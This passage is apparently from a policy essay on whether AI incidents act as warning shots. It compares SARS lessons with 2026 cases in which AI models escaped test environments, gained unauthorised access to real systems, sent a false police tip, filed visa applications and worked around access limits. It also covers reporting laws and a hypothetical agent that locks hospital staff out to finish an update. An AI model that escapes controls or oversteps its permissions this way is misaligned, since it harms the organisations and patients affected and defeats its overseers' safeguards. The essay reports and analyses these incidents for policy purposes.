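Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more pessimistic. In early 2021 he had advised people who wanted to influence AI policy to work on pandemic policy first, as a practice run. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) judged that the practice run had failed. Governments were still funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people. By his account, only a few researchers wanted that work to continue, whereas enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead with AI. He argued that anyone who expects a warning shot to change governments' minds must explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

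Gain-of-function research is an imperfect test because governments did not agree that the pandemic had started in a laboratory. Policy also changed after the period Soares considered. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. The pause came five years after the pandemic began and fell far short of a global ban.

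Commenters on the post objected that Soares had picked one bad example. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also paid to track asteroids and to fix the "Y2K" date fault in computers before either had caused a disaster. A commenter who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic had found policy work neglected and policy easy to influence. Another wrote that campaigners outside AI expect a major law to take six to ten years and several failed attempts, so a year or two of disappointment proved little.

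Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that matching past successes would not be enough. In their view, advanced AI is a harder problem than any that governments have solved, so a plan that depends on government needs evidence that some government can do better than any has before. By that standard, an ordinary, competent response to COVID-19 would have been the minimum.

The history of SARS partly supports both sides. Taiwan and South Korea show that a disaster can change a government within a few years. But almost every country experienced COVID-19 directly, so distance cannot explain the slow reforms Soares complained about. Canada had already shown after SARS that going through an outbreak does not guarantee lasting change.

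Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in a later essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, that a warning shot works only on people who have already thought about what it would mean. ChatGPT alarmed her at once, she writes, because she had spent years working out what a talking computer would imply. She writes that several other warning shots failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. South Korea's experience in 2015 fits her argument well, since its experts could copy an existing American law on emergency approval of test kits.

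### What the incidents of 2026 changed

One person who replied to Soares suggested that AI companies might slow down after a warning shot even if governments did nothing. Two of them did slow down briefly in the summer of 2026.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Its competitor Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests, and encouraged other developers to do similar checks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies paused some of their work. Anthropic also built a monitor, described in *Improving our alignment and security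 efforts*, that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

Here one company learned from another's experience in nine days, far faster than anything that followed SARS. It helped that the two companies run similar tests on similar products, and that checking had few downsides for Anthropic beyond the computing time and some embarrassment.

The US government also responded. By October President Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and signed a nonbinding accord with leading developers. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The same day the Justice Department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance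 on corporate use of AI*, 2026).

So incidents that killed nobody changed company practice and pushed Washington to act, which is more than Soares's title suggests. But he was asking whether governments would do enough to prevent a catastrophe, and a nonbinding accord leaves that question open.

### How AI differs from SARS

British planners could tell themselves that a Korean hospital was unlike a British one. That excuse is weaker when two hospitals use the same AI model. In the earlier example of two governments, a country prepared if it gave a foreign disaster slightly more than half the weight of one at home. When the same model does the same job in both countries, a foreign disaster should get nearly the same weight as a domestic one.

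The set-up around the model can still differ, and sometimes that matters. All the unauthorised access that Anthropic found in its security tests involved one outside partner's test environments, which had been left connected to the internet by mistake. A company could reasonably have felt safer if it had checked its own connections, but not merely because it used a different partner.

Countries that use the same model are also less likely to be spared. SARS took months to reach 29 countries and territories, but a faulty update to a widely used model could reach more than that in a day. There would then be no spared countries left to learn from the incident. An incident confined to one country would probably have a local cause, such as unusual permissions or a product sold only there, which would let other countries feel safe.

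Evidence about AI incidents is also harder to obtain. Doctors in any affected city could study SARS patients, but the records of what an AI model did usually belong to its developer or its customers. For this reason, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al.) proposes that developers share safety-critical information with governments and others.

Even the developer may not know what its records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed an incident from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts requested by METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Still, AI developers have transcripts to search, whereas no epidemiologist has ever had a written record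 of every step by which a virus spread.

The next incident may also come much sooner. COVID-19 arrived 17 years after SARS, long enough for Canada's stockpile to decay. Anthropic's security incidents began in January 2026, and before the autumn the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported a separate incident in its own testing of a newer Claude model. When incidents are months apart, forgetting is a smaller danger than failing to build anything in time. Singapore's infectious disease hospital opened 16 years after SARS, and AI regulators cannot count on having that long.

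Finally, a lesson about one model may stop being useful when its developer replaces it. Fever checks, a good lesson from SARS, were a poor one for COVID-19, and "do not use this version" could become useless within a year. Precautions that do not depend on the model last longer. A hospital that keeps offline copies of patient records can survive many kinds of failure, including those unrelated to AI. Some causes of failure may also outlast a model, as Shah expected. Anthropic attributes most of the cases it disclosed in October to what it calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop.

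### Who must report an incident

The EU and California already require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duty, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds deadlines. Developers that have not signed the code must still report "without undue delay".

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | In force |
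|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious security breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
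| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals or alters it; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | January 2026 |
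| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU has separate reporting duties for makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some medical software. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most of its high-risk rules until December 2027 or later.

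Reports under these rules go mainly to the government that made them. California's emergency office may pass reports to federal and state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymous yearly summary. None of the three rules requires anyone to warn a regulator on another continent, or a hospital or bank that uses the same model. Governments at least have a duty to notify WHO of disease outbreaks. International work on AI incidents is at the stage of talks, such as those described in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), about what institutions a serious incident would require.

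Other channels partly fill the gap. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell one another about threats and exploitable flaws, but Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. In July 2026 the US government announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about cybersecurity weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That group could carry a warning from one sector to another if its members treat an AI failure as a cybersecurity matter.

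### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes several cases in which a model submitted forms on real websites or got around limits on its access. The report describes the real-world impact as minimal, but the episode is still a useful test of how quickly and how far such news travels.

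Two of the cases have public dates. On 18 July, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The US State Department waited longer. It learned on 8 October that a model had submitted one visa application through its website in May and 19 more in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

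Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. If the company found it on 25 September, 69 days had already passed, and telling the police within 72 hours would have cut the total only from 81 days to 72. The deadlines in all three sets of rules start when a developer learns of an incident, so shortening them does little if nobody is looking for it. The recipients had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in their records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic called.

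The rules probably did not require Anthropic to report these cases, since nobody died or suffered serious harm. The public learned of them because the company looked for them and chose to publish.

Once it did, the news spread quickly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) appeared in Singapore the next morning. Fewer of the details spread, because Anthropic withheld some facts and the names of the organisations involved, at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was sensible, but it left foreign officials less able to check whether their own websites had the same weaknesses.

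On the day of the disclosure, the federal task force told all AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional", though it named no penalties. About a week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that addresses part of the gap in the state laws and sets up channels for reporting near misses. The guidance covers any "control incident", in which an AI agent defeats its operator's safeguards by taking significant actions nobody instructed, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident.

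Hoefer also sees a conflict between candour and liability. A frank report records what engineers knew and when, which helps other companies prevent a repeat but also helps anyone who wants to sue. In November the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report, for an initial 12 months, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent, a software vendor, is a weak source for government policy, but the idea is sound, since fear of blame helped keep Wuhan's local officials quiet in 2020.

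### An AI agent disables hospitals in one country

Suppose that in 2027 sixty hospitals in an EU country use the same AI agent to install software updates and manage staff accounts. A local company built it on an American developer's model. One night the agent fails to complete an update, identifies certain accounts as the obstacle, and disables them, which locks doctors and nurses out of patient records. For three days the hospitals cancel operations and turn ambulances away, and several patients die.

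Official reporting might start slowly. Hospital staff could at first mistake the failure for an ordinary computer fault, and the developer's deadlines begin only when it learns that its model was involved. Its lawyers might argue that hospitals which reopened after three days had not suffered "irreversible" disruption, so the ten-day deadline for deaths applied instead of the two-day one. If the developer is also covered by the American laws, officials in New York and California could receive a formal report about European hospitals that health officials in London never see.

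A British health regulator would learn of the disaster from the news within hours. Britain is outside the EU, so the EU's AI Office would have no duty to tell the regulator more. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2024 that the government's technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, and said the department should not have to learn of new harms from the press.

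Drawing the right lesson would be harder. The regulator would need to know whether the fault lay in the model, the local company's software or the permissions the hospitals had granted. Under the EU code, a developer has up to 60 days after resolving the incident to send its final report, which goes to the AI Office. Meanwhile, British hospitals could truthfully say they had never bought that agent. Some might be using the same model inside a product with a different name, and the regulator might have no list that showed this.

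Suppose the regulator concludes that no agent should be able to lock out a whole hospital. Someone then has to limit the agents' permissions, keep offline copies of records and train staff to work without computers. If the regulator issues guidance and leaves each hospital to find the money, the result could resemble Exercise Alice, which produced sensible actions that nobody was responsible for carrying out. Hospitals that did prepare would have to repeat the training as staff left and recheck the permissions whenever a supplier changed the model.

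**A bank regulator in the same country** would notice the incident more easily, since its staff may have relatives in the hospitals. But it may treat the incident as a health care problem, because banks hold no patient records and the official reports go to other authorities. An AI agent with similar powers at a bank could still lock out the people who run its payments system.

If the bank regulator sees that connection, it is better placed to act than the foreign health regulator. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers, so the regulator could ask within days which banks use the model, though a model built into another supplier's product might not appear in the register. The regulator can also send inspectors and order changes, as the agencies that spread lessons among American railways could.

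Banks would probably answer that their access controls are stricter than a hospital's. That may be true, and the difference would affect how the disaster happens, but the regulator should check, as CDC researchers checked American hospitals' precautions after SARS. It could have each bank run its agent on a copy of its systems, block an update and see whether the agent stops. It would need to repeat the test with each new version of the model, because a pass in 2027 is weak evidence about a model released in 2028.
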